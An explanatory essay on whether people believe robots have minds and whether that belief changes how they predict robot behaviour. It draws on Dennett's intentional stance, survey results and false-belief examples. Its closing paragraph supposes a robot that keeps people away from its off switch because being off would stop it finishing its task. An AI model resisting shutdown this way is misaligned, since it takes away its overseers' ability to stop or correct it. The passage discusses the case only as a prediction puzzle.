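# Whether people believe robots have minds, and whether that belief affects how they predict robot behaviour

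## Four questions about robot minds

People who live or work with robots often talk about them as though the machines had minds. The owner of a robot lawnmower may say that it "wants" to avoid the tree, or that it "thinks" the gravel path is lawn. The same owner, if asked, would probably deny that the mower has a mind. Researchers in human-robot interaction have studied both the talk and the denial, and they disagree about how the two are related. Some hold that owners predict the mower's next move in the same way whether or not they believe it has a mind. Others doubt that anyone can sincerely say a machine wants something without believing, at some level, that it does.

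Real owners do talk like this. Soma and Herstad, in *Turning Away from an Anthropocentric View on Robotics*, describe a robot lawnmower whose owners had named it Roberto. A columnist in The Irish Times (2025) wrote that the household's robot vacuum cleaner, Helen, has a favourite place, the kitchen, and would spend all day there sniffing out cat litter. The columnist then concedes that Helen has no nose and no sense of smell. Researchers also use such language. Soma and Herstad use words such as "perceive" for what Roberto's sensors do, but warn that they mean them only as metaphors. Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, find it puzzling that people treat social robots as mere designed artefacts yet willingly interact with them as if they were real agents. They try to explain this with a distinction that the philosopher Daniel Dennett drew half a century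 ago.

### Three ways to predict a lawnmower

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a thing will do. His example was a chess-playing computer, but a lawnmower would also work.

Taking the physical stance means predicting what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. The mower will not leave the charging station if its battery is flat, and its blade will stall if wet grass has packed around it. Dennett observed that people generally reserve this stance for breakdowns, where the cause is easy to find. Nobody could do the calculations needed to predict a whole afternoon's mowing by tracing every current through every circuit, though it is possible in principle.

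The design stance is much easier to use. The person predicting assumes that the thing will do what its makers built or programmed it to do, and ignores its inner workings. McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, recalls Dennett's example of a traveller who sets a motel alarm clock, which goes off in the morning without the traveller ever needing to think about the mechanism. Roberto has a boundary wire, a cable that runs around the edge of the lawn from the charging station and keeps the mower off the flowers. Anyone who knows what the wire is for can predict where Roberto will turn back, without knowing how the mower detects it. The prediction fails only if something is broken or the designers made a mistake.

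Someone taking the intentional stance ascribes information and goals to a thing, assumes it will act rationally on them, and works out what it will do. They might ascribe to the mower the goals of cutting the whole lawn and not hitting anything, and the information that there is a tree ahead. They would then predict that it will steer round the tree and carry on with the grass behind it. Dennett thought it was a small step from this to calling a machine's information its beliefs and its goals its desires.

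The information one ascribes to a robot may be wrong, and predictions have to allow for that. Suppose a mower steers by a stored map, and its owner has put a paddling pool on the grass since the map was last updated. She can predict that the mower will drive straight at the pool, because it "believes" that the grass there is clear. Design-stance predictions assume that the machine works. Predictions of this kind also assume that it is well designed, which makes them riskier, because a badly programmed mower may act irrationally.

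Dennett treats the choice of stance as a practical decision. The same person can, without inconsistency, treat the chess computer as a rational opponent during the game, take the design stance to improve its program, and take the physical stance to repair it. Dennett judged that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex to predict except from the intentional stance. By contrast, saying that a thermostat wants to keep the room at 73 degrees and knows that the temperature has fallen overnight does not help anyone who knows how a thermostat works to predict what it will do. Robot lawnmowers and most other robots fall somewhere between thermostats and chess computers.

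### What makes a state intentional

The word "intentional" in "intentional stance" is a technical term. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) define the concept as "aboutness." A belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not about anything. Desires, hopes, fears and hunches are all intentional in this sense, because each is about something.

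Intending to do something is only one kind of intentional state. An owner who says that the mower "thinks" the path is lawn ascribes a belief to it, which is also an intentional state, but doesn't say that it intends anything. The philosopher John Searle blamed some of the confusion between intentionality and intention on translation. German has two quite different words, *Intentionalität* and *Absicht*, where English has two similar ones. In 1971 Dennett wrote the technical term with a capital I to avoid the confusion.

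Mental capacities can also be divided into agency and experience. Agency covers capacities such as planning, remembering and thinking, while experience covers feelings and sensations such as fear, pain and pleasure. "It remembers which strip it has already cut" ascribes agency to a mower, and "it hurt itself on the kerb" ascribes experience. This division differs from the previous one because some experiences are intentional. A fear of the neighbour's dog, for example, is something one feels, but it is also about the dog.

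The difference matters when people are asked about robot "minds", because two people can agree on everything except the meaning of the word and still answer differently, if one is thinking of planning and remembering and the other of pain. For this reason, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, asked 66 people in Sweden about "thoughts and intentions" instead. Most respondents still chose the statement that today's robots have no genuine thoughts or intentions.

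### The four questions

The cognitive scientists Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, argued that researchers had been running together four separate questions. With the lawnmower as the robot, they look like this:

1. The reality question: do robots have minds? A possible answer is that the mower has none, because it is only a motor, a blade and a program.
2. The belief question: do people think that robots have minds? Perhaps nine owners in ten say that their mower does not.
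3. The attribution question: what kinds of mental states do people ascribe to robots? Perhaps owners say that the mower wants things and knows where the tree is, but never that it is in pain.
4. The usefulness question: does ascribing mental states to a robot help people predict it? Perhaps it helps with trees and garden chairs, and not at all with the edge of the lawn. (Thellman and Ziemke call this "the intentional stance question".)

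The answers here are invented, but each question would need a different kind of evidence. A poll could settle what owners believe but not whether the mower has a mind, since nine owners in ten can be wrong. A record of how owners talk would be evidence about attribution. To test usefulness, researchers would need to compare owners' predictions with what the mower then did, and have some assurance that the predictions came from the mental states the owners ascribed to it. Thellman and Ziemke found in 2019 that very few studies had done this. There was plenty of evidence that people take the intentional stance toward robots, but hardly any on whether it helps them predict what robots will do.

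Attributing mental states to a robot does not always help people predict its behaviour, as the example of Roberto's wire shows. Suppose the owners plant tulips in the middle of the lawn and leave the wire where it is. A visitor who thinks the mower sees flowers and wants to spare them will expect it to go round the tulips. But if only the wire keeps the blades off flowers, the mower will cut the tulips down. The visitor's attribution of a perception and a desire is coherent, but it leads to a less accurate prediction than someone could make by knowing about the wire and attributing no mental states.

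The usefulness of ascribing mental states to a robot does not show that it has them either, at least not without further argument. A chess player can beat a computer by asking what it wants to do with its bishop, and still leave open whether the computer really wants anything. Dennett has both an account of how people use beliefs and desires to predict behaviour and a theory of what beliefs and desires really are. Thellman and Ziemke point out that one can accept the account and reject the theory.

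Researchers disagree most about whether belief and attribution are separate questions. The owner who says that the mower "wants" to avoid the tree but denies that it has a mind seems to answer yes to the attribution question and no to the belief question. Thellman and Ziemke cite a 2008 study by Susan Fussell and colleagues as evidence that people may describe a robot's behaviour in mental terms but deny that it has a mind when asked directly. They suspect that the direct question prompts people to think about what is real, which they had not been doing while describing the robot. In *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, Datteri (2025) replies that it is unclear how the two questions can be separated if attributing a state to a robot means believing that the robot has it.

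### How researchers have confused them

Part of the trouble is that researchers use many different terms for largely the same thing, as Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022) found when they reviewed 155 empirical studies in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*. Psychologists who study how people understand one another have a similar problem. For *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) assembled a panel of experts to agree on a common lexicon, but the panel did not unanimously accept any definition.

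Some of the confusions that Thellman and Ziemke found involve more than wording. Chaminade and colleagues (2012) recorded the brain activity of people playing games against a person or a robot, and concluded that the players did not take the intentional stance toward the robot. They based this conclusion on having manipulated what the players believed about the nature of the opponent. But a player who is sure that the robot has no mind may still choose a move by asking what the robot is trying to do, so knowing what players believed does not show which strategy they used.

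Wiese and colleagues (2012) went further and wrote that taking the intentional stance depends on deciding whether the observed agent can have intentions. If so, the lawnmower's owner could not predict its behaviour from its wants while denying that it has a mind. Belief would then affect prediction by definition, and there would be nothing to test by experiment.

Schellen and Wykowska (2019) seem to take the same step in passing in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*. They define the intentional stance much as Dennett does, as a strategy for predicting behaviour by reference to mental states. A few paragraphs later, they write that believing one's partner in a game to be human implies taking the stance. That may well be true, but it does not follow that people who believe they are playing a machine do not take the stance.

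### Moving shapes and Donald Duck

Researchers who argue that people can ascribe mental states to things they know to be mindless often cite two examples. The older is a film from *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944). It lasts about two and a half minutes, and Heider and Simmel made it by moving cardboard cut-outs a short distance between exposures. It shows a large triangle, a small triangle, a disc, and a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes like a door. The large triangle comes out of the rectangle and fights the small one while the disc slips inside. The large triangle then follows the disc in. The small triangle opens the door, the disc gets out, and the two of them shut the large triangle inside. The large triangle breaks free, chases them twice round the rectangle and, once they have gone, smashes the walls. Heider and Simmel apologised for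 summarising the film using words like "fight" and "chase", but a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow.

Their first experiment matters most here because they gave viewers no hint that the shapes were anything but shapes. They showed the film to 34 female undergraduates and asked them to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the actions of living beings, nearly always people (two saw birds), and 19 told a connected story. In one that Heider and Simmel considered typical, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight. The remaining viewer described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, but called the large triangle "he" towards the end. In a second experiment, 35 of 36 viewers described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", but Heider and Simmel had told that group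 to treat the shapes as people.

Nobody asked the viewers whether they believed the triangles had minds. Later writers assume, surely correctly, that they did not. The viewers described and explained a film they had already watched, so they did not have to predict anything. The experiment is therefore good evidence about attribution but much weaker evidence about prediction, though Thellman and Ziemke cite it for both.

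Thellman and Ziemke give the example of Donald Duck angrily chasing the chipmunks Chip and Dale because they are stealing his popcorn. Everyone watching knows that neither the duck nor the chipmunks really have mental states, but everyone still explains the chase by Donald's anger and the chipmunks' intention to take the popcorn. Thellman and Ziemke think that people treat robots in much the same way, and that knowing robots lack mental states does not hinder prediction. Dennett had already written of chess computers that it makes no difference to the calculation whether one calls the ascribed states beliefs or something else. Applied to robots, the independence claim is that whether people believe a robot has a mind makes no difference to predicting its behaviour from the intentional stance.

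## What people say when asked whether robots have minds

Researchers can test the independence claim only if people hold different beliefs about robots. They do, though the proportions are hard to estimate. The share who say that robots have minds ranges from under 5% in one study to over 55% in another. Very few people say that today's robots in general have minds, and many say they don't know, but about half say that a particular humanoid they have just watched or met has one. Some of this difference may be real, but some comes from how researchers ask the question and whom they ask.

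### Three possible answers

Thellman and colleagues worded their question more carefully than most, but asked only 66 people. The respondents were Swedish speakers aged 18 to 60, with a median age of 27. They were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to recruit. About two-thirds said they had little or no experience of robots and AI. Each read three statements about today's robots and picked the one closest to their own view. The realist statement was that today's robots have thoughts and intentions, the anti-realist statement was that they lack genuine thoughts and intentions, and the agnostic statement was that the respondent doesn't know.

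Forty-seven people (71.2%) chose the anti-realist statement, 16 (24.2%) the agnostic one and three (4.5%) the realist one. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about eleven points either side of the first figure. The agnostic responses are probably the more useful finding, because researchers who ask only for a yes or a no cannot identify people who would rather neither affirm nor deny.

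Respondents could also explain their choice. The anti-realists mostly wrote that robots are programmed, or that they have no biology or consciousness. Several accepted that a robot could simulate thinking but said that what goes on inside it is fundamentally different. Agnostics mentioned their own limited knowledge, uncertainty about what AI might do, and the vagueness of the word "thinking". The realists also discussed the word's meaning, and wrote that robots do think in some senses of it. So a realist and an agnostic may have agreed about everything a robot can do and disagreed only about what "thinking" means.

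The same 66 people then answered about robots in principle, including future ones. Anti-realism fell to 51.5%, while agnosticism rose to 30.3% and realism to 18.2%. The changes in anti-realism and realism were statistically significant. The wording may partly explain the shift. In the English translation, the anti-realist statement about today's robots is that they lack "genuine" thoughts and intentions, while the one about robots in principle is that they cannot have any. Someone who thinks robots have thoughts of a sort, but not real ones, could accept the first statement but might hesitate over the second. The 12 people who were realists about robots in principle had a median confidence of 2.5 out of 5, against 4 for the other two groups, though with so few people the difference was not significant.

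Thellman and colleagues tested whether such answers are firm or made up on the spot. They had respondents rate 15 claims meant to make them think harder, including that bacteria can think, that thinking requires a nervous system and that consciousness is an illusion, and then asked again about robots in principle. Sixty of the 66 gave the same answer as before, including 31 of the 34 anti-realists. Thellman and colleagues take this as a tentative sign that the answers express beliefs, which people do not revise at will, rather than acceptances, which people adopt for a purpose and can drop. They concede that the exercise was short and generic. Respondents may also have wanted to be consistent within one questionnaire.

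### A robot called Ray

*It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2024) found far more people willing to say yes. It reanalysed six earlier studies with a total of 967 participants, who had each watched or taken part in an activity with the same robot. The robot, called Ray, was a humanoid with a white body shell, a projected face and an American woman's voice. A hidden operator controlled it using prepared responses. Afterwards, participants were asked whether they thought Ray had "a mind", based on what they had seen and heard. They could answer only yes or no, with no "don't know" option.

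The share of participants who said that Ray had a mind was 30%, 53%, 47%, 38%, 55% and 56% in the six studies. The 30% corrects an apparent error in the published paper. Koban and Banks's table of descriptive results lists 88 yeses and 37 noes for Study 1, which would make the share 70%. But they also report a logistic regression without predictors for each study, and the intercept of such a regression is the natural logarithm of the odds of a yes. For 88 yeses and 37 noes, it would be +0.87. They report −0.87, which fits 37 yeses and 88 noes. The intercepts agree with the table in the other five studies, so the two counts for Study 1 were almost certainly swapped. With the correction, 465 of the 967 participants (48%) said that Ray had a mind. Without it, the total would be 53%, which would wrongly suggest that most of them did.

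Even 48% is hard to reconcile with earlier reports. Koban and Banks cite Nass and Moon, who wrote in 2000 that people uniformly deny that social machines have minds, even just after treating one socially. Koban and Banks suggest that some of those people may have been unwilling to admit what they had felt after realising they had just been sociable with a very rudimentary computer. Such reluctance might fade as robots improve and manners change. None of the six studies tests this suggestion.

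People's answers may also depend on what they had seen Ray do. Two of the six samples matched the US population in age, gender, education and political affiliation. In one, people considered videos of robots behaving morally or immorally, and 38% said that Ray had a mind. In the other, people judged morally ambiguous behaviour, and 56% said that Ray had a mind. The robot and the question were the same, and the gap is much too large to be chance. However, Koban and Banks did not design the two studies to be compared on this point, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

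### Sentience in national surveys

The best figures for a whole population come from the United States and concern sentience. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) describe its results as the first nationally representative data on the subject. The researchers register their plans in advance and repeat the same questions in successive waves. They ask about "robots/AIs" together, which includes computer programs without a body. They define sentience for respondents as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering, so it falls under experience rather than agency in the terms used earlier.

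In the 2023 data, about a fifth of US adults said that sentient AI already existed. In the next wave, which surveyed 1,099 adults in November and December 2024, 17% believed that sentient robots or AIs exist, 45% believed that they do not, and 38% were not sure (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). Asked whether sentient robots or AIs are possible, 35% said yes, 25% said no, and 40% were not sure. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another wave in 2025, but the 2024 answers on sentience are the newest that the institute has published.

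The AIMS answers do not show that the public is becoming readier to see current technology as conscious, since the share who said yes was no higher in 2024 than in 2023. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), a paper on useful research questions about machine consciousness, nevertheless cites the figure of about 20% as a sign of such a change. Pauketat reports that respondents' ratings of AI's mental capacities rose between 2021 and 2023, but a person can rate a machine's capacities more highly without concluding that it is sentient.

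More people said yes in the AIMS survey than in Sweden, and fewer said no. The questions differed, so these results don't show that Americans are more credulous than Swedes. To say yes in Sweden, respondents had to agree that today's robots in general have thoughts and intentions. Americans could truthfully say yes to the AIMS question if they suspected that a single program in some laboratory had feelings, even if they were sure that no robot on the market did.

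### How the question changes the answer

The main results so far look like this side by side:

| What people judged | Who answered | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's robots have thoughts and intentions | 66 Swedish speakers | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| Robots can have thoughts and intentions | The same 66 people | 18% | 52% | 30% |
| Ray has "a mind" | 967 people who had watched or met Ray | 48% | 52% | Not offered |
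| Sentient robots or AIs exist | 1,099 US adults, national sample | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| Sentient robots or AIs exist | 1,510 US adults from Prolific | 11% | 64% | 25% |
| Sentient robots or AIs are possible | 1,099 US adults, national sample | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Sentient robots or AIs are possible | 1,510 US adults from Prolific | 41% | 25% | 34% |

The lack of a "don't know" option surely raised the figure for Ray, since some of the people who said yes would have chosen it, but it cannot explain the whole gap with the Swedish result. Even if every Swedish agnostic, when forced to choose, had said that today's robots have thoughts and intentions, the share of yeses would have been 29%, slightly below the lowest of the six figures for Ray. The rest of the gap may come from the word "mind", the respondents' nationality, or the half hour or so that some of them had just spent with a talking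 humanoid. The studies differ in all these ways at once, so nobody can tell from them how much each one matters.

Asking about possibility has a clearer effect. In both Sweden and the AIMS survey, the same people answered about the present and about what is possible, and the share who said no was about twenty points lower for what is possible. Questions that combine the two are therefore hard to interpret. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compares the views of the public with those of people who work on AI, reports answers on whether AI models are, or will become, capable of thought and consciousness. About half of each group strongly rejected the idea. They must have been ruling out future systems too, so this is a stronger denial than most of the Swedish anti-realists had made about today's robots. Those who agreed may have been thinking only of the future.

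Questions about the future can also contain assumptions. The AIMS researchers ask people to guess how many years it will be until robots or AIs are sentient, which assumes that they will be, and report that the public expects it within five. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a proposal for measuring how well countries are prepared for artificial sentience, cites another survey, of 838 members of the US public and 582 AI researchers, in which respondents gave probabilities instead. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2034 were between 25% and 30%. Giving a low probability lets respondents show that they think it will probably never happen, which is hard to express as a number of years.

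The way researchers recruit respondents affects the answers, even when the questions stay the same. Alongside the national sample, Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. Although they used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, only 11% of this group believed that sentient robots or AIs exist, and 64% believed that they do not, 19 points more than in the national sample. The Prolific respondents were also more liberal, less religious and much more familiar with AI. Of this group, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, against 29% of the national sample. Adjusting for such differences does not solve the problem, because Pauketat and colleagues found that demographics and experience with AI explained little of the gaps between the two groups on broader measures of attitude. Much research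 on how people perceive artificial minds uses Prolific, and if this result is typical, that research will tend to overstate how sure the public is that machines feel nothing.

Asking for a rating instead of a yes or no can raise the figures. In a study published in 2024, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness, and two-thirds attributed some degree of it to the chatbot. The University of Waterloo announced the result with a comment from Colombatto that, for most of the public, AI consciousness "is already a reality". That claim is stronger than the figure supports, because a person who rates ChatGPT slightly above the bottom of the scale has attributed some degree of consciousness to it, but might well answer "no" or "not sure" if asked whether it is conscious. Thellman and colleagues mention a deeper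 objection to such scales, that they treat having a mind as a matter of degree, which a yes-or-no question avoids.

Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it. The Prolific respondents had talked to machines far more often than the national sample, but they were less inclined to believe that any machine was sentient. Both results can be true, because people who sign up for research platforms differ from the public in many other ways. Together, they make it hard to predict what will happen to public opinion as people get used to such machines. In Sweden, Thellman and colleagues found no significant association between experience with robots or AI and the answer people chose.

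One poll from 2026 cannot be used as evidence about robots at all, although "robots" appears in its headline. In Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026), the polling firm reports that 68% of 1,000 US adults agreed, at least somewhat, that "non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots) experience feelings". Another 20% were neutral and 12% disagreed. The question came from a psychology conference whose attendees wrote the items for the survey, according to Verasight's *2026 SPSP Omnibus Survey Report* (2026). (The firm dates the fieldwork to 11 May on the question's own page and to mid-March in the full report.)

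Someone who is certain that dogs feel pain and that robots feel nothing should agree with this statement, since dogs are non-human entities with feelings. So all of the 68% who agreed might believe that robots have feelings, or none of them might. Other evidence suggests that animals account for most of the agreement. Koban and Banks cite a 2018 study by Edwards in which people divided humans, animals and robots into two groups by similarity. They typically put humans with animals and left robots by themselves. *AI and Consciousness*, citing work by Ladak and Caviola, also notes that people attribute much less sentience to AI than to living things. Verasight could have distinguished these views by asking about animals, nature and robots separately.

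### Thinking and feeling

People are much more willing to attribute some mental states to robots than others. The best-known evidence is *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), which introduced the division between agency and experience. Participants compared 13 characters two at a time, judging, for instance, which of the two was better able to feel pain. The characters included a baby, a dog, God and Kismet, a robot with an expressive face. Judgements about 18 capacities fell largely into the two groups, and people credited Kismet with some agency but hardly any experience.

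The people who met Ray judged it similarly. They were asked whether it had a mind and also rated 20 of its capacities from 1 to 7. In all six studies they rated its capacity to feel lowest, with averages between 2.6 and 3.7, below the scale's midpoint of 4. They rated basic capacities, such as moving on its own, highest, with averages between 4.6 and 5.5. Social and moral capacities, such as telling right from wrong, came in between. AIMS respondents also rated the ability of robots and AIs to think analytically well above their ability to feel.

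Koban and Banks call ratings of this kind mind perception, and a yes or no answer about whether the robot has a mind, mind ascription. They found that ratings of Ray's capacity to feel had the strongest connection with the yes or no answer. Averaged over the six studies, each extra point on that rating multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.76, with the other ratings held constant. For someone evenly balanced between yes and no, one more point would raise the chance of a yes from 50% to about 64%. Ratings of the basic capacities had a weaker connection, with a pooled odds ratio of 1.40, and the connection was significant in only one individual study. Ratings of the social and moral capacities had no significant connection in any study or in the pooled result. In one of the three student samples, with 76 people, none of the ratings significantly predicted the answer, but the estimate for feeling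 was in the same direction as in the others.

Seeing feeling in Ray may have led people to conclude that it had a mind, or people who had already decided that it had a mind may have rated its feeling higher to match. They gave both answers after the encounter, and Koban and Banks accept that their data fit either order. Either way, many people seem to hear a question about "a mind" as partly a question about feelings, one of the ambiguities Thellman and colleagues were trying to avoid.

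The mental states that help people predict a robot's next move are mostly not feelings. The owner who expected her mower to drive into the paddling pool relied only on a belief and a goal that she attributed to it. Someone who says that Ray has no mind because it cannot be happy may still think it can remember or plan. Most of the Swedish respondents, however, denied that robots have genuine thoughts and intentions, which are what someone taking the intentional stance relies on.

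In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2010), Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery described a simple robot called Jimmy to philosophers and to people without training in philosophy. In one story Jimmy picked out a red box, and in another it received an electric shock. The non-philosophers tended to say that Jimmy saw red but did not feel pain. The philosophers tended to deny both, as one would expect if both are conscious experiences and robots have none. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people do not group seeing red with feeling pain as philosophers do. They proposed that people hesitate to attribute pleasant or unpleasant states to a robot, and that seeing a colour is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

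In *You, Robot* (2014), Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols objected that someone who says that the robot Jimmy "saw" red may mean only that it detected the colour, as one might say that an automatic door sees people coming. If people have no other way to describe what the robot did, a yes is little evidence that they think it has an experience. When the researchers offered other descriptions, people were less inclined to say that the robot saw anything. If they are right, people appear to attribute some mental states to robots only because they lack a better word. Mental verbs in owners' talk about lawnmowers would then be weaker evidence of what the owners believe.

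Fiala, Arico and Nichols proposed that people judge whether something has a mind in two ways. One is quick and automatic, triggered by cues such as a face or movements that respond to one's own. The other is slower and draws on what a person knows, for instance that robots are machines. The two judgements can conflict. This account would explain why so many more people said yes about Ray, which had a face and talked, than about "today's robots" on a Swedish questionnaire. To test it, researchers would need to ask the same question, with the same choice of answers, of people who had met the robot and people who had only read about it.

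## The argument that belief makes no difference to prediction

People disagree about whether robots have minds, so one might expect them to disagree about what robots will do next. The independence claim says that they need not. Nobody seems to have set out the full argument for it in one place, but it goes roughly like this:

1. To predict a robot from the intentional stance, a person ascribes beliefs and goals to it, assumes that it will act rationally on them, and works out what it would then do in its situation.
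2. The person can work this out without deciding whether the ascribed states are real.
3. So two people who ascribe the same states to the robot, and agree about its rationality and its situation, will make the same prediction, even if only one of them believes that it has a mind.
4. People who believe that robots have minds and people who deny it do ascribe the same states to robots, and are equally ready to take the intentional stance.
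5. So believing that a robot has a mind makes no difference to predicting its behaviour from the intentional stance.

Steps 1 to 3 come from Dennett and are hard to fault. Step 4 is a claim about how people behave, so it needs empirical evidence.

### Dennett and McCarthy on what the states are called

In 1971 Dennett argued that it is misplaced to doubt whether a chess computer really has beliefs and desires. Calling the computer an intentional system only means that one can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. One player may think about the computer's beliefs and another about its "information-store", but the name makes no difference to "the nature of the calculation", and both will expect the same move. In a later passage, which Stephen Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett adds that one decides on practical grounds whether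 something is an intentional system, without asking whether it really has beliefs.

The remark about calculation is strictly about words. Someone could talk of an information store while being convinced that the computer has a mind, or talk of its beliefs as a joke. To extend the remark to convictions, one has to add that a player's opinion about whether the beliefs are real helps no more in finding the next move than the name does. This seems right, because once the player has supposed that the computer has noticed the threat to its queen, the player can infer nothing more about its move by adding that it really noticed.

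A chess player who says that the computer "has the information" instead of "believes" is still taking the intentional stance. Dennett imagines a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. The sheik possesses the information in it in one sense, but cannot act on it. A chess computer uses its information to choose a move, so it must possess that information in a stronger sense, which Dennett calls an analogue of belief. Likewise, a person who says only that a robot "has the information" that there is a tree ahead, and predicts from this that it will turn, is still ascribing something very like a belief.

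McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argues that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or repair it. It can be useful even to someone who has the complete program and could, in principle, predict everything by simulation, because the simulation might run a billion times too slowly. The program's current state is usually hidden, and what people can find out about it may be easiest to express as a belief. A programmer may also find a fault faster by asking what the program falsely believes than by reading the code from the start.

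All of McCarthy's reasons concern limits on what people can find out and compute. Those limits are the same whether or not someone believes robots have minds, so believers and deniers have the same reasons to take the intentional stance. McCarthy thought it correct to say that even a thermostat has beliefs, while Dennett set aside the question of whether such beliefs are real, but they recommended much the same practice.

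### The cup in the left-hand cupboard

Dennett put the question that a predictor asks in a general form: what is the most rational thing for the machine to do, given its goals, its constraints and its information, including any misinformation? One can write this as a function:

predicted action = f(B, G, R, S)

B stands for the beliefs the person ascribes to the robot, and G for the goals. R is the person's assumption about how the robot's beliefs and goals lead to an action. For Dennett, the assumption is that the robot acts rationally. S is the situation, including the actions open to the robot. M, the person's own view about whether the robot's mental states are real, may be realist, anti-realist or agnostic, and it does not appear in the brackets.

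Suppose a household robot sees someone put a cup in the left-hand cupboard. Its camera then goes off for a minute, and while it is off, someone moves the cup to the right-hand cupboard. When the camera comes back on, both doors are shut, and a person asks the robot for the cup. Which cupboard will it open first?

Someone who believes that the robot has a mind (a believer, for short) might reason that it saw the cup go into the left-hand cupboard, still thinks it is there and wants to fetch it, so it will open the left one. A denier would say that the robot doesn't really think or want anything. But the denier can suppose, in order to work out what it will do, that it "thinks" the cup is on the left and "wants" to fetch it, and will also predict the left one. For both of them, B is that the cup is on the left, G is to bring the cup, R is that the robot will look where it takes the cup to be,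 and S is a kitchen with two closed cupboards. They disagree only about M. (Datteri doubts that a denier can strictly attribute a belief at all.)

The example is a false-belief task, a kind of test that Dennett outlined in 1978 and that psychologists later turned into an experiment for children. Thellman and Ziemke recommend such tasks for research on robots. If the cup had stayed in place, people could have predicted correctly from its location alone, without considering the robot's information. Because the cup moved, anyone who ignores what the robot saw will predict the right-hand cupboard and be wrong. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the person took the robot's information into account. It is weaker evidence that the person used the intentional stance, because an engineer who knows that the software stores each object's last observed position could get the same answer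 from the design stance.

In the example, the believer and the denier agree because they have the same B, G, R and S. The example cannot show that real believers and deniers would choose the same ones. M has no direct effect on the prediction, but it will have an indirect effect if a person's view about robot minds influences which beliefs and goals they ascribe to the robot, or how rational they take it to be.

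### Four claims in one

"Belief makes no difference to prediction" can therefore mean at least four things:

| Claim | What it says | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Given the same ascribed states, assumptions and situation, believers and deniers make the same prediction | With everything else the same, only the believer expects the left-hand cupboard |
| Ascription | Believers and deniers ascribe the same states to the robot | Only believers expect the robot to get bored |
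| Readiness | Believers and deniers are equally ready to take the intentional stance | Deniers ask how the robot was programmed instead |
| Accuracy | Believers and deniers predict the robot equally well | One group is right more often than the other |

Dennett's point establishes only the calculation claim, and does so almost by definition. If a prediction depends only on B, G, R and S, two people who agree about all four must make the same prediction. The other claims concern what people do before they start calculating, or how well they predict in the end, and any of them could be false even if everyone calculates exactly as Dennett describes.

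Believers and deniers would predict a robot's behaviour equally accurately if they took the intentional stance equally often, ascribed the same states and made the same assumptions about the robot. But they could also be equally accurate while ascribing different states, either because the difference doesn't matter for the behaviour being predicted or because their mistakes balance out. So an experiment that finds equal accuracy does not show that believers and deniers ascribe the same states to a robot.

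Thellman and Ziemke go well beyond the calculation claim. They write that they know of no evidence that people's beliefs about the reality of a robot's mental states affect their "disposition or ability" to predict its behaviour, meaning how readily or how accurately they predict it. Datteri points out that Thellman and Ziemke report only a lack of evidence for an effect, which is different from evidence that there is no effect and might be a reason to look for one.

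They then drop the cautious wording and say that, for the purpose of predicting, it does not seem to matter whether the predictor believes in the states. Later they say that studies from Heider and Simmel onwards show that the ability to predict from the intentional stance is independent of such beliefs. But Heider and Simmel's viewers had nothing to predict. And so few studies had measured people's predictions of robots that we would expect no evidence of an effect whether or not there was one.

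Thellman and Ziemke also cite evidence from research on children. In some false-belief tasks the researcher asks where a character thinks an object is, and in others where the character will look for it. A large 2001 meta-analysis found that the type of question made no significant difference to how well children did. Thellman and Ziemke suggest that this supports Dennett, and it does support the remark about words. But the meta-analysis compared types of question, and testing the claim at issue requires comparing people who believe that the character has a mind with people who don't.

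Thellman and colleagues, writing with Bergsten and Datteri, are more guarded in 2026. They say that little is known about how people's views on whether robot minds are real influence their interactions with robots, and that believing something can affect attitudes and behaviour differently from merely accepting it for a purpose.

### When the believer expects boredom

If the person at the table sends the robot back with the cup and asks for it again, twenty times in a row, the denier expects the twentieth trip to go like the first. The believer thinks anything with a mind would be fed up by then, and so expects the robot to slow down or refuse. Both have taken the intentional stance, but their predictions differ because only the believer has ascribed frustration to the robot.

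Fear of being switched off is a less clear case. If someone reaches for the off switch, a believer who thinks the robot is afraid will expect it to back away. But a denier might expect the same without mentioning fear, because a robot with the goal of bringing the cup and the information that it cannot do so once it is off has a reason to keep people away from the switch. A denier cannot predict bored behaviour in this way, because the goal of fetching a cup gives the robot no reason to stop fetching it.

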